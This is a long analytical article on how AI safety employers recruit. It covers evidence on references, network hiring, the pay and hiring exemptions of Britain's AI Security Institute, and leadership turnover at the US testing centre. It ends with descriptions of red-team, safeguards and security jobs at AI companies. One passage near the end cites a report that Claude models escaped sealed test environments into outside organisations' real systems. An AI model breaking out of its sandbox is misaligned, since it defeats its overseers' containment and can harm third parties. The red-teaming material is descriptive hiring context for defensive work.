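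The table leaves out job references, and the evidence on them is thin. *Content of Qualitative Feedback Provided During Structured, Confidential Reference Checks* (Hedricks, Rupayana and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1984 review that found an average validity of 0.26 from just ten correlations, and a 2004 study of structured telephone references for customer service staff that found 0.25, or 0.36 after adjustment. Three of the 2018 paper's four authors worked for a company with its own reference-checking system. *Reference Checking*, guidance from the US government's personnel office (OPM), rates references as better predictors than years of experience but worse than ability tests. QIC-WD's *Reference Checks*, a summary for child welfare agencies, warns that practice varies greatly and calls for more research.

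None of this directly tests the references that AI safety employers value most. In an ordinary reference check, the candidate chooses the referees, who tend to be positive and may fear a lawsuit if they aren't. An employer who rings a trusted colleague avoids part of this problem. Such a reference may well predict performance better than 0.26, but the colleague may also favour people who think as they do. Month-long trials and fellowships aren't in the table either. The closest comparison is a work sample, but several months of observation probably reveal more than a task of a few hours.

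The research also helps explain why beginners struggle. Sackett and colleagues point out that work samples and job knowledge tests generally don't suit entry-level jobs where people learn the skills after they are hired. Employers that rely on these methods will tend to choose people who have already done similar work.

Commenting on Nick's post, Anaeli V. argued that if only a tenth as many people applied, the best of them would not be noticeably worse. As a rough check, suppose an employer gives every applicant a structured interview with a validity of 0.42 and hires the top scorer. With 50 applicants, the expected performance of the person hired is at about the 83rd percentile of all applicants. Adding another 450 applicants raises it to about the 90th.

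The calculation also overstates the advantage of the larger pool, because a small team can't properly interview 500 people and has to reject most of them after a quick look at their CVs. Another commenter liked the idea of closing applications after the first 70 or so, which would save everyone time but favour people who hear about jobs early.

### Who loses when employers hire through networks

People who live in London, Washington or the San Francisco Bay Area find it easier to meet employers, work alongside them and get the right references. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* concludes that personal connections seem to be the most promising way for a generalist to get a first job in the field, because most fellowships select for research skills. Zurek, who wrote it, entered the field through a six-month fellowship that brought her to the Bay Area and gave her a mentor and contacts. She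 can't imagine becoming a field-builder from outside the community without a similar opportunity.

Not everyone can move for six months. In the discussion of *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026), Emily Marais wished for openings that didn't require relocating for months at a time. A commenter on Nick's post, who had small children and hadn't been to a top college, saw no point in applying if employers could fill their jobs with committed graduates of elite colleges. Policy staff often have to live near the government they work on, but there is much less reason to concentrate research or operations jobs in a few cities.

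Networks may also exclude the experienced people employers say they need. Alex Parry, another commenter on Nick's post, said that candidates with a couple of years in effective altruism jobs could beat people who had held much more responsible positions elsewhere. He based this on conversations with mid-career professionals, and some readers downvoted his comment. But if he is right, employers are themselves causing part of the shortage of senior managers.

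Personal recommendations can also be unfair to women. The Conversation's *Will checking character references really help you find the best candidate* describes research in which letters about women contained more faint praise and hedging than letters about men. The bias did not appear when referees filled in a structured questionnaire.

The main defence of cautious hiring is that poor hires use up scarce supervision. According to MATS, organisations can't risk them because the time a senior employee spends on a poor hire isn't available for anyone else. An organisation's size also affects how much risk it can take. When a commenter on Nick's post praised Google for preferring quick learners to deep experts, another replied that Google had almost 50,000 employees at the time and could take more risks with each one. Zarosa added that an organisation has to remain cost-effective and can't hire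 people just because they want jobs.

These are good reasons to be careful, but they don't show that a candidate the employer already knows is better than a stranger. An organisation that never hires strangers can't learn how well they would have done. Hiring this way also harms the rest of the field. A commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* argued that if 300 to 500 people apply for each post, employers may turn away many who are about as capable as the person they hire, and some of these people eventually give up and work in other fields.

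Some remedies would cost little. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek suggests that fellowships tell rejected candidates when they met the standard and, with their permission, share their applications with similar programmes, which could let the candidates skip the first stage there. Organisations that MATS interviewed wanted mentors to complete a standard evaluation of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. Fellows could then show it to employers who had never met them or their mentors. But only fellows would get this evaluation, so it would do little for the great majority of applicants, whom the fellowships reject.

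## How does the UK AI Security Institute recruit on public pay?

AISI competes with AI companies for staff, but it is part of the civil service, so its pay has to fit grades that were not designed for AI researchers. To raise pay, it adds a large allowance to an ordinary salary. Many AI safety employers fill posts through people they trust, but the law normally requires AISI to hire through fair and open competition. To hire faster, it has obtained permission to make some appointments without open competition.

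### A salary in two parts

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its researchers and engineers a civil service base salary plus a "technical talent allowance". According to *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, AISI's page for job applicants, the allowance is part of their normal pay and they can spend it as they like. Most technical offers total between £65,000 and £145,000, depending on the role and the candidate's experience. These posts sit outside the government's usual pay framework for digital and data specialists because, AISI says, they require deep expertise in frontier AI.

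The distinction between salary and allowance matters mainly for pensions. A 2025 advert, IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, offered £145,000 at the top level, made up of a £68,770 base and a £76,230 allowance. AISI's employer pension contribution is 28.97%, which sounds generous beside most private schemes, but it applies to the base alone:

- 28.97% of the £68,770 base is £19,923.
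- 28.97% of the full £145,000 would have been £42,007.

Someone at the top level therefore got pension contributions worth 13.7% of total pay, about £22,000 a year less than a civil servant with an ordinary salary of £145,000 would have got. These amounts are only a rough guide to the pension's value, because the civil service scheme pays a retirement income based on pensionable pay, not on contributions saved in a personal pot.

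The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, AISI* advert lists a pension contribution of £24,624, which is 28.97% of the full £85,000 salary. But according to AISI's adverts for similar posts, the contribution applies only to base salary. The base at that level was £42,495, which would have produced a contribution of £12,311. The most likely explanation is that a standard form multiplied the headline salary by the pension rate.

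Total pay has not risen since 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed on 30 September 2026, has the same range of £65,000 to £145,000, although the split between base salary and allowance has changed.

| Level | Total pay, old and new scales | Old base | New base | Employer pension contribution on new base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £11,545 |
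| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £21,613 |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) raised its base salaries between February 2026, when it was still advertising the old base at level 3, and August 2026, when its *Expression of Interest* listed the new ones. The base rose by 11.6% at level 3 and by 8.5% at the top level, but AISI cut the allowance by the same number of pounds, so total pay stayed the same. A researcher at the top level gets £1,690 more in pension contributions, which makes the whole package about 1% larger. Prices have almost certainly risen by more than that.

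If AISI keeps adjusting pay this way, its technical staff will gain very little from future rises in civil service salaries. They can still earn more by moving up a level, but the published scale ends at level 7.

Besides early access to models, AISI offers plenty of computing power and freedom to publish without pressure to build products. Staff get at least 25 days' leave, five days a year for learning, and the option of working from government offices in several other cities. AISI's adverts don't show how much pay people will give up for these benefits.

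### Hiring without open competition

The Civil Service Commission regulates how departments recruit. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act allows it to exempt an appointment from fair and open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it or if the appointment lets someone take part in a government employment scheme. Departments use the first ground to bring in people with rare skills for a fixed period.

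The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how AISI came to use these exemptions. In 2024 AISI told the Commission that it wanted to hire some of the most sought-after people in the field, who were used to starting work about a week after applying. In its business case, the department added that the team had to be set up quickly and that the necessary skills weren't available elsewhere in government.

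The Commission responded by piloting what it calls class approvals. It agreed to a category of appointments in advance, and AISI could then hire a small number of people within it. The conditions covered what kind of role AISI could fill and how it had to assess candidates, including through technical and behavioural interviews. AISI had to report on its appointments, and the Commission monitored whether it kept to the conditions. Once satisfied, the Commission let AISI make more appointments this way, and it has since extended the approach to other organisations.

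As another safeguard, the Civil Service Commission publishes the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 and above, which covers directors and more senior officials. Its *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) includes a Head of Testing at AISI, on a 24-month temporary appointment, and a Head of Alignment. The Commission updates this information every six months but leaves out people whose names are confidential and those who accepted a post but never started. Most researchers are below Pay Band 2, so the list can't show how many people AISI has hired through exceptions.

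Other figures don't establish the number either. The Civil Service Commission considered 442 exceptions across the whole civil service between January and November 2025, slightly fewer than in the same months of 2024, according to its *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends* (2025). Of the 442, 176 were for posts at Pay Band 2 or above. The document doesn't give a figure for AISI. DSIT's *Response* to questions about appointments since July 2024 lists only three exceptions for August, all below the senior civil service. The department said this was a typical number and that many of its recent exceptions were for technical staff at AISI.

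Class approvals help AISI compete for good candidates who have offers from AI companies, because it will often lose them if it needs two months to advertise, sift and interview. The drawback is that people outside AISI's networks may not hear about a post in time, or at all. AISI reduces this risk by advertising many of its technical jobs publicly, and the conditions on interviews mean that nobody can be hired on a recommendation alone.

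It is harder to judge how well the arrangement has worked, because the Commission's account gives no figures for how many people AISI hired, how long each appointment took or how the recruits performed. The account is a success story from the two organisations that designed the system, with approving quotations from both. The one-week expectation also looks doubtful as a general rule, because most people with a job have to give more than a week's notice and AISI's selection process has too many stages to fit comfortably into a week.

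### From application to offer

For technical posts, AISI asks for a CV and a short written statement. Candidates then take one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test, and have two to four interviews, including one with the institute's leaders.

AISI's Misuse Red Team attacks models, builds software that automates the attacks, and passes its findings to officials and developers. Its job advert describes the hiring stages in more detail. After an initial assessment, a candidate may have a screening call, a research interview, a technical assessment, a behavioural interview and a final interview with senior leaders. AISI can skip some of these stages for a particular candidate.

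The team wants both research scientists and research engineers, and people can combine the two roles or alternate between them. It accepts applications from junior to principal level, and looks for hands-on research experience with large language models, publications at leading conferences or journals, and the ability to pursue one's own ideas without much direction. AISI presents these as examples of what it values, so candidates don't need all of them, but a junior applicant with that record would still be unusual.

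AISI also takes applications for jobs that don't exist yet. Its August 2026 expression of interest is open to researchers with ideas for controlling and investigating future AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), even if their work fits none of AISI's current projects. Recruiters will contact them if a suitable post opens at AISI or a related government team. This helps AISI hire quickly later, but applicants could wait a long time for an answer.

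### Nationality and security vetting

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. Applicants for non-technical posts have to meet the ordinary civil service nationality rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain in the UK or settled status as an EU citizen.

Not every technical advert has offered this flexibility. The one for *Research Scientist, AISI*, which used the old pay scale, described recruitment by fair and open competition, applied the ordinary nationality rules and ruled out visa sponsorship. The newer Misuse Red Team advert encourages people to apply even if they don't meet the ordinary rules. A foreign researcher who saw only the older advert could easily have concluded that AISI wouldn't consider them.

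Being allowed to take a job does not automatically allow someone to see secret material. Everyone AISI hires for the red team must pass a criminal record check and the government's basic pre-employment screening. AISI strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check, and some posts require further vetting.

| Type of vetting | UK residence usually needed |
|---|---|
| Counter-terrorist check | At least 2 recent years |
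| Security clearance | At least 2 recent years |
| Developed vetting | At least 10 years |

The 2025 advert for a researcher in strategic awareness required security clearance and a willingness to go through developed vetting. An American who had just arrived in London could therefore be an excellent candidate for the red team but have no realistic chance of getting the strategic awareness job.

Temporary contracts make the problem worse. Someone who moves to Britain for a 24-month appointment may reach two years' residence just as the contract ends. If AISI doesn't extend it, AISI will have paid for two years of expertise without being able to use much of it in classified work. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports a similar complaint that slow and restrictive clearance keeps experts without a long history in the UK from sharing what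 they know in classified settings. It also reports frustration with rigid promotion structures, which a higher starting salary wouldn't fix.

### Policy and operations staff

AISI needs people to run the organisation, deal with other departments and turn test results into advice for ministers. These staff don't get the technical allowance, and their pay is closer to that of the rest of the civil service.

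In 2026 AISI advertised for a pay and reward lead at £44,620. A technical employee at level 3 has a lower base salary, £39,850, but an allowance brings their pay to at least £65,000. Employer pension contributions narrow the gap only slightly. The pay and reward lead gets £12,926, for a total package of £57,546, compared with £76,545 at the bottom of level 3.

The difference also affects management. The AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, an undated advert from before or around the institute's change of name, offered £81,000 to £117,800. A deputy director on £81,000 would earn less than the lowest-paid level 4 researcher, but would have the larger package if the usual civil service pension applied to the full salary. Even at the top of the range, the deputy director's salary is lower than a level 6 researcher's.

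AISI presumably pays technical staff more because AI companies compete hardest for them. But experienced operations managers are also scarce, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, and AISI offers them no equivalent supplement in these adverts. AISI may be able to rely on career civil servants, who already know how government works and are used to these salaries. That helps more with filling policy posts than with attracting senior managers from technology companies.

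Applicants for these jobs normally submit a CV, have two to four interviews and sometimes give a presentation or do a take-home task. AISI tells them that they needn't answer in the STAR format (situation, task, action, result), which candidates are often expected to use in civil service interviews but outsiders may not know.

Hiring for the pay and reward lead was still quite formal. Applicants wrote up to 750 words on how they met the criteria. Those who got through had a conversation of up to half an hour, a structured interview with a short exercise, and a meeting with a panel of senior officials. The interviewers assessed four civil service "behaviours", including leadership and delivering at pace. Applicants whom AISI rejected before the interview got no feedback. Good candidates who missed out could go on a reserve list for 12 months and receive an offer for a similar job without applying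 again. Fellowships and charities could cheaply keep a reserve list too.

### Who has joined, and who has left

AISI's size is the simplest evidence that it can recruit. The deputy director advert gives a total of around 250 staff, and in June 2026 AISI reported more than 100 technical staff. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report carried by the Indian Express, gives a figure of roughly 100 employees, which probably covers only the technical staff. If so, AISI employs more people in policy, operations and other supporting work than in research and engineering.

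AISI recruits from intelligence agencies, universities, non-profits and technology companies, and some of its policy and operations staff used to work at the prime minister's office. For example, Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the red team, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. His case shows that the offer can appeal to someone with well-paid alternatives, but AISI hasn't published how many people have turned it down.

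Several leaders have left their posts or changed roles since 2025, and the best-documented moves were within government. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, became interim director general for AI in the department that housed AISI. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Adam Beaumont, former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him. Henry de Zoete was director by September 2026, and in November de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as joint directors. AISI's leadership has changed at least three times in little more than a year.

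Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser, and *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) confirms that she would divide her time between the two jobs. A year later, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced her appointment as vice-chair of AISI and as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. AISI lost much of her time but gained a colleague who could speak directly to the prime minister, which may have been a good exchange because the institute can't block the release of a model.

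AISI has also lost senior scientists. Geoffrey Irving was still its chief scientist in June 2026, but by November AISI's page for applicants listed him as the former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. The page doesn't explain why they left or where they went, so their departures don't show whether AISI is losing people to better-paid jobs.

The advert for a pay and reward lead is better evidence that AISI is worried about this. It describes pay and retention as top priorities for the director and the chief technical officer, and the labour market as very different from that of most of the civil service. The person hired would work on the technical allowance, prepare proposals for individual senior staff, compare AISI's pay with the market and develop "non-standard reward approaches". But it isn't clear from the advert whether many people have already left or the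 leaders want to prevent that.

Some staff will also leave because of how AISI hires, whatever they think of the pay. The first specialists it appointed under class approvals started in 2024 or later. If they had 24-month terms like the Head of Testing, their appointments began to run out in 2026. When an appointment ends, AISI has to find a way to keep the person or recruit someone else.

No public source seems to give a turnover rate for AISI as a whole or for its technical staff. Parliament hasn't produced one so far either. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request to meet his House of Commons committee and had then proposed a date when its members were away. The committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, and the letter doesn't mention AISI's own staffing. A useful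 turnover figure would separate resignations from fixed terms ending and moves elsewhere in government, because those other departures are weak evidence about pay.

In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money could pay for more researchers and computing power, but it won't by itself raise the £145,000 limit on the published pay scale. AISI could therefore have the budget for another senior scientist and still be unable to match that person's current salary.

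## Why has the US government's AI testing centre struggled to keep staff and leaders?

Technical staff at the American centre, CAISI, can earn up to $197,200. At $1.36 to the pound, that equals the £145,000 maximum at Britain's AISI. But CAISI has a much smaller budget, hires only US citizens and has lost two directors since April 2026. The turnover among its leaders is well documented, but there is far less evidence about how many other staff have left.

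### How CAISSI hires

In February 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, advertised for a Member of Technical Staff to test American and foreign models, track AI progress, build testing software and brief officials. In the advert on USAJOBS, the federal government's job site, NIST said it was using "direct-hire authority" because it had a severe shortage of candidates.

This authority lets managers skip much of the usual federal procedure. NIST's personnel office checks which applicants meet the minimum requirements and passes all their applications to the official who chooses. Nobody ranks the applicants, and military veterans get no preference. The official can fill several posts from one advert, and other NIST managers may see the applications too. Like AISI's exemptions from open competition, this should save time, but the centre still advertised the post publicly.

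Applicants sent a résumé of no more than two pages and answered questions about their technical qualifications. They could also answer four unscored written questions, but had to certify that they had done so without help from a consultant or an AI model. Only experience, not degrees, counted towards the minimum requirements.

The words "severe shortage" in the centre's job adverts are mainly a legal label, so they are very weak evidence of how many people wanted these jobs in 2026. ExecutiveGov (2019) reports that when NIST got wider direct-hire powers, it marked scientific and engineering posts in its upper pay bands as having a critical shortage. That was four years before the centre existed. The centre's USAJOBS adverts for a cyber specialist and a Member of Technical Staff also share the same wording.

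Seven months later, none of the centre's six teams was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026. The page gives no reason. The teams may have been full, or the centre may have lacked money for salaries or been waiting for a permanent director.

The centre can also add expertise without filling ordinary federal posts, as government agencies do when they host fellows placed by outside organisations. One of its teams takes part in a research associateship programme run through the National Academies, and in December 2025 NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentioned guest researchers and collaborations with non-profits.

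The job also has conditions that would put some candidates off. Staff work in person in Washington or San Francisco, and the citizenship rule excludes the many foreign researchers at American universities and AI companies. New employees must pass a drug test and file a confidential report on their finances within 30 days, then again every year. An engineer who still owned shares in her former company would have to list them, and federal conflict-of-interest rules might keep her from testing that company's models, which are probably the ones she understands best.

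Job security is weak too. The appointment can be extended to as long as four years without another competition, but it may begin with a one-year trial. When the trial ends, the employee loses the job unless someone certifies in writing that keeping them advances the public interest. Officials can consider the agency's needs and goals as well as the person's performance, so a good tester could lose the job because priorities changed. Even if this rarely happens, it is a serious risk for someone who has left a secure job and moved across the country.

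### What it can pay

FreshGovJobs' *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), a copy of the February advert, lists a salary of $121,785 to $197,200. NIST has a few wide pay bands and links pay to performance, rather than using the General Schedule, the ordinary federal scale of 15 grades. The advert covered two of these bands. The pay figures in the table come from NIST's Washington chart (2026).

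| NIST band | Equivalent ordinary grades | Pay in Washington, 2026 | Specialised experience required |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV | 13–14 | $121,785–$187,093 | One year, including technical AI research or building software systems |
| V | 15 | $169,279–$197,200 | One year, including designing research methods or systems and leading technical teams |

Wide bands give managers more choice over where to set someone's salary, but they don't raise the maximum, which is $197,200, the same as on the ordinary scale. This ceiling leaves little extra pay for people who manage others. A supervisor in band IV can earn at most $10,107 more than a colleague who supervises nobody, and in band V the maximum is the same for both. Research managers are already hard to find, and these rules give a good researcher almost no financial reason to become one.

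Pay barely changes from year to year. A research post that NIST (2025) advertised in December 2025 offered $120,579 to $195,200, and both ends of that range rose by only about 1% in January.

The one legal way around the ceiling is a federal law, set out in GovInfo's *Hiring critical technical experts*, that lets the Commerce Secretary appoint scientists and engineers at NIST outside the normal rules on hiring and pay. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §275*, the Secretary can hire up to 15 people this way and pay them as much as the Vice President's salary. The power expires in August 2027, but a Senate bill described in congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would extend it through 2035.

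No public source seems to show how many of these places NIST has filled, or whether any of the experts work at CAISI. The centre would also struggle to afford them. Fifteen people paid $197,200 each would cost almost $3 million a year in salaries alone, about 30% of the money Congress gives the centre, and the special power is meant to allow higher salaries than that.

### Two directors in four months

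Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026 and left the post four days later. Transformer reports that the White House intervened to remove him, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked for the company. His quick departure is undisputed, but the explanation for it comes from press reports, not a public statement by the administration.

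Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. If the Washington Post is right, the people who chose Burns either didn't check whether his former employer would be a problem or didn't tell the White House. That looks more like poor coordination than a settled rule against people from Anthropic, but an Anthropic researcher thinking of applying can't know which it is.

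Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed his departure and said that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also lead the centre for the time being. The department didn't explain why Fall had left.

Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that a department official said Fall's appointment was understood to be temporary from the start. Straight Arrow News called Fall the third AI testing chief the administration had lost in about a year, but if the official is right, his departure is weaker evidence of trouble than that count suggests. It would also mean that the department spent three months without finding a permanent director. Raman had reportedly been assessing candidates for several weeks before Fall resigned.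 According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the centre still had no permanent director on 8 November, and Raman was running both the centre and the much larger agency above it.

### Who the staff report to

Officially, CAISSI reports directly to the NIST director. Two press reports describe a less formal arrangement, and both depend on unnamed sources.

The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a Reuters summary that CNA published on 12 October. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the change. Reuters couldn't immediately reach the White House or the department for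 comment, and the report didn't name the officials.

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This supports the earlier account, but the former officials may have been describing the same plan, and it isn't clear whether the three people have moved.

The White House then confirmed on 19 November that Cairncross was leaving (CBS News, *White House national cyber director leaving his post, official says*, 2026). Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, took over as acting director, according to *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026). If the three officials did move as planned, they lost one of their two new bosses within six weeks.

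Supporters of the move told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics worried that officials might change or suppress its findings to suit the technology industry. The centre's tests had little effect on the decision to take Anthropic's models offline, so testers might welcome a boss who could get future results to the people deciding, but they might leave if that boss asked them to tone those results down. Neither report gives an example of anyone altering a result.

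### How much money would help

Kratsios told a House hearing in July that recruiting for government is hard in general and harder for testing experts, who could easily make more money in the private sector (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

Congress gave the centre $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. The Associated Press calls this about an eighth of AISI's budget, while Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times the centre's. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer counts $15 million for the centre, adding half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. The sources roughly agree on AISI's budget, which works out to about $80 million from the Associated Press's comparison and a little under $90 million from Transformer's.

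If the average employee costs $200,000 a year, including benefits (an invented but plausible figure), a budget of $10 million would cover only 50 people and leave nothing for computing, travel or outside experts. That fits with the comparison to AISI, which has around 250 staff. This is more than three times as many as the centre, so the centre would have fewer than about 83.

In June the House Science Committee unanimously backed a bill, H.R. 9363, that would establish the centre in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill provides $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount, then withdrew it because nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer's sources give a more practical reason, that a House rule stopped the committee from going above $20 million. Roll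 Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) confirms that the committee put off changes to the funding. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the larger amount.

A bigger budget would pay for more staff and computing, but it wouldn't lift the $197,200 pay ceiling for most staff. The bill would make an exception for up to 15 technical experts, whom the centre could hire at high executive pay rates, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9363*. It would also require a director within three months of becoming law and yearly reports to Congress covering talent gaps, among other subjects. Those reports could be more useful than the "severe shortage" label if they gave the number of vacancies and resignations.

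Transformer suggests that establishing the centre in law would make it more stable and might help it attract people. That seems likely to help recruit engineers who worry that a new administration could close the centre. But a deadline for naming a director wouldn't have kept Burns in the job, because the White House could meet the deadline and still remove the new director soon afterwards.

### Reasons other than pay

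Pay doesn't explain the best-documented departures. Burns had already accepted the job when the White House removed him, and nobody has publicly linked Fall's resignation to money. Pay may well explain why engineers turn the centre down, but Kratsios isn't a neutral witness. The Information reported that the Commerce Secretary had invited him and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months before October. If so, the invitation came before Kratsios testified and gave him a reason to talk about salaries rather than the administration's decisions.

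The comparison with AISI also suggests that pay is only part of the problem. The two institutions have similar pay ceilings for technical staff, but AISI has grown to several times the centre's size. The comparison is imperfect because the best-paying AI companies are based in the US, so the centre's staff probably give up more pay. Budgets could also explain most of the difference in size. But several other things make the American job less attractive at any salary.

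In June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why. The centre had previously published reports on Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. A researcher who can't publish has less to show the next employer, and other scientists can't check the work or build on it. The restriction matters more in a job that may last at most four years than in a permanent one. AISI, by contrast, uses the freedom to publish to attract applicants.

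The centre's limited legal authority probably matters less, since AISI can't block a release either and people still join it. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* lists a ban on regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority among the bill's highlights, so the bill wouldn't increase the centre's authority.

AISI seems to have more influence than the American centre. According to Transformer, the OpenAI and Anthropic documents that credit AISI with finding vulnerabilities list none found by the American centre. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of security flaws across federal agencies. NDTV notes that the centre wasn't among the named participants, although its parent, the Commerce Department, was. This evidence is suggestive at best, because companies decide which findings to publish,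 the centre may report some of its results privately, and it could have contributed to Gold Eagle through the department.

There is a risk of exaggerating the centre's decline. In July Transformer reported that it was still testing models and was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models, was its head of AI safety. The Associated Press mentions departures without saying how many people left or who they were. Without a turnover rate, it is impossible to say whether the centre loses technical staff faster than AISI or an AI company.

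### Tours of duty

Kratsios's proposed solution was to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", or limited periods of government work. He didn't say how long a tour should last. The centre's existing appointments, which have a four-year limit, are already similar.

Short government appointments have clear advantages. Someone with a mortgage may be able to accept a much lower salary for two years but not for a whole career. People who come straight from an AI company also know how the newest models work and which tests the company's staff consider weak. The government gets that knowledge without having to match the company's salaries indefinitely.

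But the centre would have to recruit constantly. If it had 40 technical staff who each stayed for two years, it would need 20 new people every year, and each would spend some time learning the job. A one-year trial would take up half the tour, so employees would already be thinking about their next job when they found out whether they could stay. The centre could reduce this problem by employing a core of managers permanently and using tours for specialists, but it would then need to pay the managers competitively.

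Tours also create a conflict of interest that financial disclosure only partly solves. A tester who hopes to return to OpenAI after two years has a reason not to annoy the company, even if she has sold all her shares. The centre could keep her away from OpenAI's models, but it would then lose some of the knowledge it hired her for. A company could make tours more attractive by promising to take employees back afterwards, but that would make the conflict worse.

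The treatment of Burns is an even bigger obstacle. The AI companies are the obvious places to look for people with recent experience of the most capable models, but the White House reportedly removed Burns as director because he came from one of them. More money would help candidates who can't afford the pay cut, but it wouldn't protect them from a dispute between the president and their former employer. The administration could easily reduce that risk by deciding whether a candidate's work history is acceptable before making an offer.

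## How do AI companies and outside evaluators staff red teams and safety posts?

Private employers pay far more for this work than the British or American government. The lowest salary that METR (2026), the non-profit evaluator, advertised for technical staff was $285,548, 45% above the $197,200 maximum at CAISI. AI companies pay similar or higher salaries and also offer shares. METR says it still can't hire enough people, and the companies fill many of their safety engineering jobs with existing staff.

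### The jobs inside an AI company

Anthropic's March 2026 advert for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* describes a red-team job focused on hacking. The researcher designs experiments that draw out a model's best performance. This matters because a criminal would keep trying, and a model that fails with poor tools may succeed with better ones. The researcher also builds the software that runs the experiments and turns the results into demonstrations for officials and the public. In one sample project, AI attackers and AI defenders compete on the same network. In another, a model works on bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

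Anthropic wants applicants for this post to have deep cybersecurity expertise, experience in AI agent research and strong programming skills. A record of finding previously unknown security flaws or competing in hacking contests helps. The company expects applicants to care about AI safety, but familiarity with the research is optional. Everyone hired must move to San Francisco before starting.

The biology posts are similar. In early 2025, Anthropic advertised for a *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (CBRN, Biosecurity)* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The engineer would connect specialist biological software to a test of what the model could do, and brief outside research groups on the results. The job required no professional experience in AI safety. A biologist on such a team might spend one day writing questions that only someone with laboratory experience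 could answer, and the next checking the model's answers for mistakes that would ruin a real experiment. In another 2025 advert, Anthropic sought engineers to build the tests for catastrophic risk that it needs to carry out its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for training and releasing models.

Safeguards engineers turn the red team's findings into product defences. They build filters that block dangerous requests, look for accounts that repeatedly try to get around them, and check that each new version of the model hasn't reintroduced old vulnerabilities. If a filter blocks requests for instructions on making a nerve agent but also blocks a toxicology student's legitimate questions, they need to refine it.

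Nearly half of the AI companies' job board postings ask for information security engineers, who have to keep intruders out and prevent the company's own models from escaping. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how Claude models left test environments that were supposed to be sealed and got into the real systems of outside organisations. Evaluators need security staff too, because AI companies won't share secrets with an organisation that can't protect them. METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security* advertises one such post.

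The head of a risk programme decides which dangers the company tests for and has to tell the executives when a result should delay a launch. There are very few of these jobs.

### Research is easier to enter than production

The employers MATS interviewed said that frontier AI companies usually have different people invent safety techniques and build them into products. Outsiders can get jobs inventing the techniques, especially if they know how to evaluate language models or are clearly committed to the mission. To build the techniques into products, companies rely heavily on engineers they already employ.

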